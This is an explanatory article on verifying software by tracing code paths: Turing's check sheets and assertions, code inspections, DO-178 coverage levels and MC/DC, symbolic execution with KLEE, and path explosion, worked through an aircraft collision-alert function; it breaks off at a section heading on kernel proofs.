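# Tracing code paths to verify software, and what can replace it when the logic is learned

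## What does it mean to trace a program's paths?

Software verification means establishing that a program meets its requirements. One of the oldest methods is to follow the program step by step along every path it can take and compare what happens on each with the requirements. This method suits programs whose steps somebody wrote down. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern image recognition and language models, learns its behaviour from examples instead, so engineers who want to verify one have had to look for other methods.

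A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. An early manual, *Programmers' Handbook (2nd Edition) for the Manchester Electronic Computer Mark II* (Turing and Brooker, 1952), explains that the machine takes its instructions from consecutive lines of its memory until one makes it jump to another line. Such a jump can depend on the sign of a number in the calculation, so the machine may take different courses depending on how the calculation is going. Programmers call the point where the courses split a decision. A decision may rest on a single condition ("the pilot has muted the alert") or on several joined by "and" or "or".

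A path is one complete route through a program, fixed by the outcome of every decision. A trace is the step-by-step record of what the program did on one input. Many inputs can follow the same path, but each produces its own trace because the values differ. Traces of ordinary programs are exact. *Alan Turing's Manual for the Ferranti Mk. I* (2000), Robert Thau's transcription of Turing's 1951 handbook, gives the reason as Σᵣ₊₁ = Φ(Σᵣ), where Σᵣ is the whole state of the machine after step r and Φ is a fixed rule that turns each state into the next. Anyone who knows the starting state and the rule can work out every later state by hand.

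To judge a trace, one also needs a specification, a statement of what the program must and must not do that is precise enough to check. *Reasoning about Programs*, a University of Washington teaching text, uses the example of a program that takes in any number from one to a million and prints half of it. This description leaves unclear whether the program should print 1 or 1.5 when given 3. It also leaves unclear whether the input can be a fraction. A tester could try all million whole numbers, but if fractions are allowed, there are too many inputs to try and the tester has to reason about the program instead.

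### A function with two decisions

Suppose an aircraft's software includes a small function that warns the pilot of other traffic. It switches an alert on if another aircraft is less than 500 metres away and getting closer, then switches the alert off if the pilot has muted it.

```
collision_alert(distance, closing, muted):
    alert = off
    if distance < 500 and closing:
        alert = on
    if muted:
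        alert = off
    return alert
```

There are two decisions here, each with two outcomes, and the second comes up whatever the first one yields. That makes four paths.

| Under 500 metres and closing? | Muted? | What happens on the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the alert goes on and stays on | on |
| yes | yes | the alert goes on, then off again | off |
| no | no | the alert never goes on | off |
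| no | yes | the alert never goes on, and muting sets it to off a second time | off |

Now add a safety requirement: muting must never silence an alert about an aircraft less than 100 metres away. To trace the function for an aircraft at 80 metres that is closing, with the alert muted, one writes down each step and its effect:

1. The alert starts as off.
2. The first decision asks whether 80 is less than 500 and whether the aircraft is closing. Both are true.
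3. The alert goes on.
4. The second decision asks whether the pilot has muted the alert. This is true.
5. The alert goes off.
6. The function returns "off".

At step 3 there was an alert about an aircraft 80 metres away, and at step 5 muting silenced it. The function violates the requirement, and the trace shows the line where this happens.

A muted, closing aircraft at 300 metres follows the same path to the same result, which the requirement allows at that distance. A tester who tried only that aircraft would have found nothing wrong. So a careful reader works out which inputs can take the path, as well as what happened on one run. Here, every muted, closing aircraft under 500 metres takes it, including those under 100. Symbolic execution, a technique that runs a program on unknowns instead of particular values, automates this kind of reasoning. Changing the second decision to "if muted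 and distance is at least 100" fixes the error. At 80 metres that decision is now false, so the alert stays on.

The fault was easy to find because people wrote the function's decisions, so the decision to silence the alert was at a definite place in the code. The names "distance", "closing" and "muted" refer to the same things as the words in the requirement, so a reader can compare the two without first working out what a variable stands for. Each step is also small enough to check against the requirement on its own. Even a reader who knows nothing about aircraft can see that the number 100 appears in the requirement but not in the code.

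The trace alone did not reveal the fault, though. Recognising that silence at 80 metres was wrong required something outside the program, which testers call a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in their research survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a procedure that tells a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and attribute the term to William Howden's work of 1978. Oracles can be quite simple. Howden's 1981 list, which the software-testing site DevelopSense reproduces, includes tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal design descriptions.

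Barr and colleagues define the oracle formally as a partial function from what happened in a test to "true" or "false". "Partial" means that it gives no answer for some tests. For example, the muting requirement makes silence at 80 metres a failure, but doesn't specify whether an unmuted alert should sound at 450. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, they write, an oracle cannot be both. Where no specification or automatic check exists, a person has to judge each result, which they describe as how most testing in industry works.

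### Checking by hand, from Turing to code inspections

People began checking programs this way almost as soon as programs existed. Turing's handbook distinguishes two methods. In their extreme forms, the "theoretical" method means giving a watertight mathematical proof that a routine does what its author claims, and the "experimental" method means running the routine on a variety of starting values and passing it if the claims hold each time. Turing thought both had weaknesses and recommended a third practice, the "check sheet", for everyday use.

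A check sheet is a trace written by hand in pencil. Each row holds the instruction, the content of the accumulator (the register where the machine does arithmetic), and any line of the store that the instruction changed, with its new content. The handbook's first example multiplies 27 by 2 through repeated addition. Turing advised people filling in the sheet to forget what the routine was for and how it worked, because otherwise they would tend to write down what an instruction ought to do. His own example contains this mistake. Decades later, Thau noticed that one jump on the sheet goes to the start of the routine, where Turing evidently wanted it to go, but the instruction as written would have sent the machine one line further on.

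Turing had already worked out a stronger method, which he presented in "Checking a large routine", a talk given in Cambridge on 24 June 1949 at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer (Turing Archive, *AMT/B/8*). *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces much of the paper. Turing's paper opens with a sum of five four-digit numbers, 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768, which come to 26104. Because of the carries, someone who sees only the total must check the whole sum at one sitting. If the author also writes down the total of each column, the checker can verify the columns one at a time, in any order, and then do one small addition. Turing proposed that programmers do the same for their routines by making "assertions" about the state of the machine at chosen points.

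His example computes n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, using only addition. An outer loop (a stretch of repeated instructions) counts r upwards. In each round, an inner loop turns r! into (r+1)! by repeatedly adding r! to a running total u, while s counts the additions. The assertion inside the inner loop is that u equals s·r! and that a second stored number, v, equals r!. Adding v to u makes the total (s+1)·r!, and raising s by one then makes the assertion true again. Checking that single step covers every round and every n. Someone tracing runs instead would have a new path to follow for each value of n, because a larger n means more rounds.

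The checker must also confirm that the routine stops. For this, Turing had the programmer name a quantity that decreases at every step and reaches zero when the machine halts. In the factorial routine, it is 2⁸⁰(n−r) + 2⁴⁰(r−s) + k, where k marks the position in the flow chart. The large multipliers ensure that finishing an outer round always lowers the total, even though the inner count restarts.

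Thau judges that the paper had little influence at the time. It was also hard to read, because the printed version had lost every factorial sign. Robert Floyd took up much the same idea in 1967, writing the assertions directly onto the flow chart, and researchers in program proof have built on that form since.

In industry, teams traced paths together. IBM had used formal inspections for several years before their inventor, Fagan, published the method in 1976, according to O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes meetings of about four people (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester) that last no more than two hours. One of them, the "reader", paraphrases the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the others look for errors, meaning any deviation from the specification.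 The team notes each error but doesn't try to fix it in the meeting.

Fagan reports that inspections of a 4,439-statement program, written by two programmers at the insurer Aetna, found 38 errors per thousand statements in the design and code. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use found none, so the inspections caught 82 percent of the errors found. This is only one program, and the percentage excludes any errors that were never found, but it is a respectable result for a method that relies on people reading aloud. Most of the logic errors were missing logic, like the absent 100 metres in the collision function.

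However, a reader can take every branch without taking every path. Two readings of the collision function would satisfy Fagan's rule, one for an unmuted aircraft that is near and closing and one for a muted aircraft that is far away. Together they take both branches of both decisions, but neither follows the path with the fault.

### The other kind of program

In 1948, a year before the factorial proof, Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper about machines that could learn, which he called "unorganized machines". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, regards them as a very simple form of today's neural networks. On that view, program verification and neural networks both go back to Turing's work in 1948 and 1949.

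A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the outputs a score for each thing the photograph might show. The network computes its outputs using neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant of its own, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The most common such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input x and computes max(0, 2x + 1). An input of 3 gives 7. An input of −2 gives a total of −3, so the ReLU returns 0.

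A network for the collision alert might look like this, with made-up weights and the muting left out. Let x₁ be the distance in hundreds of metres and x₂ the closing speed in tens of metres per second. The network has two neurons in the middle and one output, and the alert goes on if the output is above zero.

- First neuron: h₁ = ReLU(−0.9·x₁ + 0.4·x₂ + 2.1)
- Second neuron: h₂ = ReLU(0.7·x₁ − 1.2·x₂ + 0.3)
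- Output: y = 1.5·h₁ − 0.8·h₂ − 0.6

For an aircraft 80 metres away and closing at 20 metres per second, x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 2. The first neuron's total is −0.72 + 0.8 + 2.1 = 2.18, which is positive and passes through. The second neuron's total is 0.56 − 2.4 + 0.3 = −1.54, which becomes 0. The output is 1.5 × 2.18 − 0 − 0.6 = 2.67, so the alert turns on. For an aircraft 900 metres away and receding at 10 metres per second, the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 7.8, and the output is −6.84, so the alert stays off.

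Larger networks repeat this arrangement. Their neurons are usually organized in layers, and in the simplest design each neuron receives the activations of every neuron in the previous layer. A network that chooses among several answers, such as whether a picture shows a chair, a television or a couch, has one output for each answer and picks the answer with the largest output. Albarghouthi also cites a theorem that networks of this form, given suitable weights, can approximate any continuous function. The same few operations can therefore perform very different tasks, if someone can find the right weights.

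Training is the search for those numbers. An engineer collects examples with known answers, such as thousands of recorded encounters between aircraft, each labeled with whether an alert was due. The weights start out more or less random. The training program runs the network on some of the examples and measures how far its outputs are from the labels. It then uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more examples, often millions of times. The engineer chooses the examples, the layout of the neurons and the measure of error, and the training program sets the weights.

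People mostly use training for tasks whose rule nobody knows how to write. Turing could check his routine against the definition of a factorial, but as Albarghouthi points out, there is no such definition for recognising a cat in a picture or translating English into Hindi correctly.

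## How is path tracing done on safety-critical software?

A small team can trace every path through a short function by reading it. The software in an airliner is far too long for that, so its makers test it and measure coverage, the share of the program's statements, decisions or paths that the tests exercised.

In civil aviation, the rules on coverage come from a standard called DO-178. Its publisher, RTCA, dates the first edition to 1981 and the current one, DO-178C, to 2011 (*DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*). The standard isn't law. A circular from the US regulator, the FAA, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes it as one acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, but a manufacturer who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. In practice, it has been the main way to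 get approval for decades. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate ‘78*, says this of the previous edition, DO-178B, and adds that the purpose did not change in DO-178C. The coverage levels did not change either, so they are still well explained in a tutorial on DO-178B written jointly by engineers from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

### Four levels of coverage

The collision alert's two decisions, "distance < 500 and closing" and "muted", are enough to show how the levels differ.

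Statement coverage requires tests to execute every statement at least once. One test achieves this for the alert function if the alert is muted and an aircraft is 300 metres away and closing. The function turns the alert on, turns it off and correctly returns "off". If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first decision, the same test would execute the same statements and still pass. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives a similar example and treats statement coverage as a bare minimum.

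Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Two tests achieve this for the alert: a closing aircraft at 300 metres, unmuted, and a closing aircraft at 600 metres, muted. Because both aircraft are closing, both tests would still pass if the programmer had left out the "closing" condition.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay fixed. This takes three tests for the alert's first decision.

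| Test | Distance | Under 500 metres? | Closing? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 metres | yes | yes | true |
| 2 | 600 metres | no | yes | false |
| 3 | 300 metres | yes | no | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance condition, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the closing condition. The decision changes in both cases. The remaining combination, a distant aircraft that is flying away, does not need a test. If the code used "or" instead of "and", tests 2 and 3 would now fail.

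The tester has to leave the alert unmuted in all three tests. Otherwise the function returns "off" whatever the first decision was, and the tester can't see that decision's effect. A fourth test, with muting on, covers the second decision.

The saving from modified condition/decision coverage grows quickly with the number of conditions. To test an "and" of n conditions, one test sets them all to true and n further tests each set a different condition to false, for a total of n + 1, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Ten independent conditions therefore need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. In *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, Chilenski and Miller (1994) presented the criterion's purpose as getting most of the benefit of trying every combination with a number of tests that grows only linearly with the number of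 conditions.

Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce Chilenski's count of the logical expressions in five airborne units from 1995. Of 20,256 expressions, 16,491 had a single condition, and for those MC/DC is no harder than decision coverage. Only 77 had more than ten conditions, but two of these had at least 36. Running every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second, whereas 37 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

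A minimal set of tests is also fragile, because some combinations can't happen on a real aircraft or would be unsafe to set up. Lee and Nam (2025), in *EQ-Robin*, show this with an expression derived from TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft:

(a and (not b or not c) and d) or e

Six tests are enough for the expression's five conditions. In the set Lee and Nam print, only one pair of tests shows the effect of a. Both tests have b and d true and c and e false, and a is true in one and false in the other. If the aircraft can never be in the state required by the test where a is false, the set falls short of full MC/DC. Another pair can then show the effect of a, because a also decides the outcome when b is false and c is true. Lee and Nam's program looks for such substitutes. It rewrites the expression in equivalent forms, works out a six-test set from each, and stops at the first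 set the tester can run. They demonstrate it on this one expression and only outline a wider evaluation.

Path coverage means testing every path, which takes four tests for the alert. It is the most demanding criterion for routes through the code, but meeting it does not guarantee MC/DC. For example, four tests at 300 and 600 metres, muted and unmuted, cover all four paths, but if the aircraft is closing in every test, they don't check whether "closing" matters. DO-178 does not require path coverage at any level, since larger programs have too many paths. However, NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on measuring coverage, lists paths tested against possible paths as an example of a metric for safety-critical components.

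### From the requirement to the code and back

How much coverage a piece of software needs depends on how much harm its failure could do. Under DO-178, a safety assessment of the whole system determines each piece's level. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, and the requirements are less strict at each lower level.

| Level | Requirements that tests must cover | Code coverage that tests must reach |
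|---|---|---|
| A | high-level and low-level | statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | high-level and low-level | statement and decision |
| C | high-level and low-level | statement |
| D | high-level | none |

NASA also requires full MC/DC, the strictest measure, for its safety-critical software. It cites the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, which has a similar rule for its most critical category.

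The requirements column matters as much as the code column. DO-178 calls for recorded links from each requirement through the design and the code to a test, and back again. These links are a large part of the evidence that the standard's objectives have been met. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator's counterpart to the FAA circular, explains that the standard sets those objectives, describes activities that can meet them, and specifies what evidence should show that they were met.

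For the rule about muting, the chain might look like this:

1. The high-level requirement is the rule itself: no muting below 100 metres. George Romanski, who heads the verification company Verocel, says in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that requirements of this kind express what the software should do at its boundaries with the rest of the system. They need not reflect how the program works inside.
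2. The design turns this into a low-level requirement, detailed enough to program from: switch the alert off only if the pilot has muted it and the distance is at least 100 metres.
3. The programmer writes the corresponding line, "if muted and distance is at least 100", and records which low-level requirement it implements.
4. A tester reads the requirements, without working from the code, and writes tests with their expected results. For a muted, closing aircraft, the alert should be on at 99 metres and off at 100 and 101.
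5. The team runs the tests, compares the results with the expected ones, and measures which parts of the code ran.

The three distances in step 4 follow the tutorial's advice to test every comparison just below its limit, at the limit and just above it. MC/DC alone requires only one value on each side. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, a value must be no more than 5,000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC for this rule, but they would still pass if the programmer had typed 500 instead of 5,000.

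The fault in the original alert function is of this kind. The function passes all four tests that gave it full MC/DC, which used aircraft at 300 and 600 metres, but it fails the test at 99 metres. Somebody wrote that test only because they started from the requirement, which is why DO-178 requires the team to check that the tests cover the requirements before checking coverage of the code.

Under DO-178B, a team can't write its tests by looking at the code and picking inputs that reach every part of it. Someone who works from the code can't notice a requirement the programmer forgot, and will tend to accept whatever the program returns as correct. Turing warned the users of his check sheets about much the same habit.

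The team then traces back from the code to the requirements, looking for code that no test reached. For example, the alert function might have an extra, untested branch that silences it while the aircraft is on the ground. NASA's handbook distinguishes four explanations for such a gap, and each needs a different response.

- A requirement may be missing: the aircraft needs this behaviour, but nobody wrote it down. The team adds the requirement and a test for it.
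- A test may be missing: the requirement exists, and nobody tested it. The team writes the test.
- The branch may be dead code, which no requirement calls for and the software doesn't need. The team can delete it.
- It may be deactivated code, meant for a different configuration of the aircraft. The team makes sure that it can't run by accident in this one.

Sometimes a coverage gap reveals a mistake that the tests missed. In one of the tutorial's examples, the requirement is "A and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer typed "B and exactly one of B and C". Four tests based on the requirement all return the expected answer. Coverage analysis still finds a gap, because in the two tests where B is false, the mistyped B makes the whole expression false regardless of the rest. To close the gap, the engineer goes back to the requirement and writes a test with A true, B false and C true.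 The program returns false when the answer should be true.

### How engineers measure coverage

Testers usually find out which parts of a program ran by instrumenting it, which means using a tool to insert extra instructions that record each time execution reaches them. These instructions make the tested program slightly different from the one that will run on the aircraft. Hayhurst and colleagues suggest running the same tests on both versions and comparing the results.

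The extra instructions rarely matter when testing one isolated function, but they can when testing the complete system, which has real deadlines to meet. Weiss, Schulz and Wittner (2026), in *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software*, measured the overhead on SQLite, a widely used database program, running on an ordinary Arm processor. A standard instrumentation tool made the code 62.5 percent larger and the run 147 percent longer. On other programs the overhead can be close to zero. They see this unpredictability as the real difficulty, because testers can't work out the timing of the real program from a run of the instrumented one.

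Another way is to use the trace unit built into many current processors, which outputs a signal when the program's control flow changes. Equipment outside the chip collects the signals, reconstructs which instructions ran, combines the results from many tests and maps the instructions to lines of source code. The software isn't modified, so a test can run for hours or days on the version that will ship.

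Working back from the trace to the source code is the difficult step. A program called a compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that the processor executes, and it rearranges the code to make it faster. The obvious translation of "if a is zero, set b to 42" contains a jump that skips the assignment when a isn't zero, and the trace unit records whether the processor took the jump. An optimising compiler may instead use a single instruction that stores 42 only if a is zero. Without a jump, the trace looks the same whether or not a is zero. The alert's line "if muted, set the alert to off" has the same form. In another example, the compiler computed "(A and B) or C" by arithmetic on the three values, so the trace contained none of the information needed to measure MC/DC.

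Weiss and colleagues propose small additions to the source code that stop the compiler from merging the conditions of a decision. Each condition then keeps its own jump, which is visible in the trace, and the counting takes place outside the chip. On the SQLite test, this made the code 1.3 percent larger and 15.6 percent slower. That is a large improvement, but the figures cover one program on one processor, and they come from people who work for the companies that sell the tools and have applied for a patent on the method.

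Weiss and colleagues would also change the order in which teams work. Many projects report coverage from tests of isolated functions because it is easy to measure there. Weiss and colleagues would instead start with tests of the integrated system and examine each gap in coverage. The team then adds a test or a missing requirement, deletes the code, or records why the gap is acceptable, for instance because triggering the condition on real equipment would be dangerous. The goal is for all code to be either covered or justified. They also point out that a figure of 100 percent applies to one build of the software. Code left out of that build doesn't count as untested, even if another version of the product contains it.

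Ordinary coverage reports have a similar gap between source code and machine code. Tests that execute every source statement may execute only 75 percent of the machine instructions, or fewer, according to an estimate by the testing specialist Boris Beizer that the tutorial repeats. At level A, the team has to separately verify any instructions the compiler produces that don't correspond directly to the source. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) presents a tool for comparing source code with machine code, which engineers had found difficult because few tools supported it.

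These coverage measurements don't show that the software is correct because, as Weiss and colleagues write, "a defect that is executed is a covered defect."

### Running the program on unknowns

Symbolic execution follows a code path for all values at once, rather than for one set of values as a test does. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints, does the algebra. James King described the technique in 1976 in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*. The following example applies it to the original alert function.

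1. The tool replaces the inputs with unknowns: d for the distance in whole metres, c for "closing" and m for "muted". It also notes that d can't be negative.
2. At the first decision, both outcomes are possible. The tool makes two copies of the run. One copy carries the constraint that d is below 500 and c is true, and the other carries the opposite.
3. Each copy reaches the second decision and splits again, depending on m. There are now four copies, one for each path, and each has its own list of constraints, called the path condition. On the path where the alert goes on and then off, the path condition is: d < 500, c is true, m is true. The result there is "off".
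4. The requirement is that the result must be "on" whenever d is below 100 and c is true. The tool adds the negation of this to the path condition: d < 100, c is true, and the result is "off".
5. The solver looks for values that satisfy everything on the list. It can return d = 99, closing, muted.
6. The tester runs the ordinary function on those values. It returns "off", which confirms the fault.

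The solver finds no solution on the other three paths. On one, the pilot hasn't muted a near, closing aircraft, so the result is "on", which contradicts the negated requirement. On the other two, the first decision is false, so the aircraft is either at least 500 metres away or not closing, which also contradicts the negated requirement.

After the repair, the second decision reads "muted and distance at least 100", so the path that silences the alert carries the constraint d ≥ 100. The negated requirement still requires d < 100. No number satisfies both, so the solver reports that no solution exists. This rules out a failure on this path at every distance, which tests could do only by trying every distance. The same check finds no failure on the other three paths, so the repaired function meets this requirement for every input.

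Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) built KLEE, the landmark tool, to work on real programs with little or no preparation. At every branch, KLEE uses its solver to find which directions are possible, then follows each of them. At every risky operation, such as a division or a memory read, it uses the solver to check whether any input on the current path could cause an error. Programmers can add their own checks by writing assertions into the code, much like Turing's. If the solver finds a failing input, KLEE saves it as a test that anyone can run on the normal program.

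One example in the KLEE paper is tr, a 169-line program that replaces characters in text. Within two minutes, KLEE produced 37 tests that together executed every statement the program could reach. It also found that after an opening bracket, the program kept moving through its input without checking whether the text had ended. KLEE constructed an input on which this error made the program read memory that didn't belong to it.

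The main trial used all 89 programs in Coreutils, the basic commands of many Unix systems. KLEE ran for about an hour on each. Its tests covered 84.5 percent of the lines, compared with 67.7 percent for the tests the developers had built up over 15 years. In total, Cadar and colleagues applied KLEE to more than 452 programs, totaling over 430,000 lines of code, and found 56 serious bugs. Ten of these were in Coreutils, including three that had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. The developers confirmed and fixed the Coreutils bugs within two days and added versions of KLEE's tests to their collection.

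These are strong results on code that many people had already tested. But the coverage figure is for lines, which is close to the weakest level in DO-178. The comparison also favours KLEE somewhat, as its makers acknowledge, because the developers' tests check whether a program's output is correct, while KLEE looks only for crashes, similar low-level errors and violated assertions. To find wrong answers, the team had KLEE compare 67 programs with independently written versions of the same commands. Differences between the two versions revealed real errors, but the comparison would have missed an error present in both. In 2008, KLEE also couldn't treat fractional numbers as unknowns, so the alert's distance would have to be in whole metres.

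Engineers still do much of their MC/DC testing by hand. According to Lee and Nam, they typically read through the decisions in the code, choose inputs and enter them into a commercial coverage tool. Solvers can generate these tests and account for combinations that cannot occur on the aircraft. Lee and Nam caution that these methods may need a lot of computing, that engineers may find them hard to follow, and that the results can depend on the solver's settings. Certification is another obstacle, because a test that a tool derives from the code has no expected result, and DO-178 calls for expected results to come from the requirements.

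Without the 100-metre rule, there would have been nothing to negate in step 4, so KLEE would have gone through the alert function without reporting an error.

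## Where does path tracing fail on ordinary software?

The alert function has four paths, so a person or a solver can follow all of them. Most programs have far more, because each decision that doesn't depend on earlier ones doubles the number of paths. A row of n such decisions gives 2ⁿ paths, so 30 give more than a billion and 300 give a number with 91 digits. Engineers call this growth path explosion, and loops make it worse. If the aircraft's software calls the alert function once for every aircraft nearby, one aircraft gives 4 paths, two give 16 and ten give over a million. If the program sets no limit on the number of aircraft, the number of paths is unlimited too.

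### Merging, bounding and approximating

A symbolic execution tool can merge paths that rejoin. After the alert function's first decision, the tool has two copies of the run, one with the alert on and one with it off. It can replace them with a single copy in which the alert's value is the formula "on if d < 500 and c is true, otherwise off". This loses no information. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) gives a similar example.

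But merging means the solver has to solve longer formulas. In a loop that would otherwise produce about m separate states, the merged description can grow with the square of m or faster, according to *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023). The paper proposes merging only states whose constraints follow a common pattern. According to a later survey, *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), merging and pruning make it feasible to analyze larger programs without fully solving path explosion, and the solver is still the main bottleneck.

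A tool can also bound its search by limiting how many times a loop runs. With at most three aircraft nearby, the loop around the alert function has 85 paths, and a tool can check them all. But if the program's table has room for only three aircraft, a fourth causes a fault that the search misses. Some tools therefore use the solver to check whether the loop can ever run past the bound. If it can't, the bounded search has covered every path.

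Abstract interpretation gives up exact values instead. The tool keeps a coarse description of each variable, such as the range it lies in, and runs the program on those descriptions. To check the repaired alert function for near aircraft, an engineer can run the tool with a distance between 0 and 99, "closing" true and "muted" unknown. The first decision is true for the whole range, so the alert goes on. The second, "muted and distance is at least 100", is false for the whole range, so the alert stays on. One pass covers 200 combinations of inputs. In a loop, the tool widens its ranges until another round doesn't change them, and the result holds for any number of rounds.

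The drawback is false alarms. If the engineer starts the same tool with all distances at once, then after the first decision it records only that the distance is 0 or more and that the alert is on or off. It doesn't record which distances go with which alert state, so it reports a possible violation even though the function has none.

### Paths that no input can take

Suppose the alert function had a third decision, "if distance > 800", which adds the aircraft to a list of distant traffic. Three decisions give eight paths, but two of them require the aircraft to be both closer than 500 metres and farther than 800, so no test can follow them. A solver finds this contradiction immediately.

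Other cases are much harder, such as a decision that depends on whether three whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Nobody knew whether such numbers existed until 2019, when the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three with 17 digits each. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can determine, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a whole-number solution. A path condition can contain any such equation, so no procedure can identify every infeasible path either. Real computers limit the size of their numbers, so a tool could in principle try them all, but that would often take far too long.

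An uncovered path may therefore need another test or be impossible to execute, and sometimes no tool can tell which. In practice, engineers give the solver a time limit and examine any unresolved paths by hand. Weiss and colleagues' rule that all code should be either covered or justified allows for this, although a written justification depends on the engineer's reasoning being sound.

### Programs that run at the same time

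So far the alert function has run alone, but on a real aircraft another program would be updating the distance and direction of the traffic at the same time. Suppose this program records a new aircraft by writing first its distance, 80 metres, and then its direction, closing. If the alert function runs between the two writes, it combines the new distance with the previous aircraft's direction. If the previous aircraft was flying away, the alert stays off. Both programs are correct on every path when they run alone, and the failure needs a particular order of events that testers may never produce.

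The number of possible orders grows very quickly. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.5 trillion. Many of these orders have the same effect, because swapping two steps that use different data doesn't change the result. Partial-order reduction uses this fact to check only one order from each group of equivalent ones. It helps less when the programs share a lot of data.

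One proof can cover all the orders. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, running on eight processor cores. In concurrent separation logic, each piece of memory has an owner at any moment, and a program may use only what it owns. The proof can then follow one core at a time, instruction by instruction, and the rules of the logic guarantee that its conclusions hold however the cores interleave. To meet such rules, the program that updates the traffic data would have to keep ownership of the distance and the direction until both described the same aircraft.

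### The missing path

None of these techniques helps if the code is missing a path it needs. Four tests with a closing aircraft, at 300 and 600 metres, muted and unmuted, follow all four paths of the original alert function, and it returns the right answer each time. Path coverage is complete, yet the function still silences the alert at 80 metres. The programmer forgot to write a branch for distances under 100 metres, so the coverage tool has no untested branch to report.

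*seL4*, a paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues about an operating-system kernel they proved correct, gives an even shorter example. A line of code divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Tests with 4 and 2 and with 8 and 16 take both branches and pass. With 0 and −1, the division fails because the larger number is zero. Here too the code lacks a necessary branch, a check for zero.

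KLEE's built-in check on divisions would catch this error, but a person has to supply a rule about muting. If nobody wrote the requirement down, a reader who knows what the aircraft needs has the best chance of noticing that it is missing.

### Does high coverage mean good tests?

Even complete coverage can leave faults behind because of missing paths. Coverage might still be a useful guide if test suites with higher coverage usually found more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using five open-source Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 smaller suites by picking tests at random from each program's test suite, with 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on).

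Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutation testing to measure how well a test suite finds faults. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a copy if at least one test fails on it. They calculated the share of all copies that each suite killed, and the share it killed among copies whose changed line it had executed. The second measure shows how thoroughly a suite checks the code it reaches.

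They ranked the suites by coverage and by kills, then compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 when they agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Larger suites naturally have more coverage and kill more copies. When suite size was ignored, the correlations between coverage and the share of all copies killed were 0.79 to 0.95. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was mostly low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still a useful guide there.

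The test suites ranked in nearly the same order whether measured by statement coverage, decision coverage or a close relative of MC/DC. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore suggest that aviation's MC/DC requirement may add cost without necessarily improving quality.

That last suggestion goes further than their data. On the strictest measure, the complete test suites of the five programs reached only 9 to 70 percent coverage, while a level A team has to reach full coverage or justify every gap. Some earlier studies found that coverage helps only at very high levels, and Inozemtseva and Holmes, who review those studies, acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect. They also treated a changed copy of a program as harmless whenever the program's full test suite failed to detect the change. Up to 35 percent of the copies fell into this group, and some of them probably contained real faults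 that the tests missed.

Holding the number of tests constant is also more useful to researchers than to developers. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that developers rarely compare many suites for one program. They have one suite and want to know whether it is any good. Across a large set of open-source projects, coverage predicted how many mutants a suite killed, and statement coverage was the best predictor. The two results are compatible because teams usually raise their coverage by adding tests.

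Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, revisited the dispute by comparing coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing. They proposed a way to estimate the probability that a test suite meeting a given criterion will detect a given fault. For someone running a project, it still seems sensible to follow the 2014 advice and use low coverage to find where tests are missing, while treating high coverage alone as weak evidence that the tests are good.

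### Proving a whole kernel

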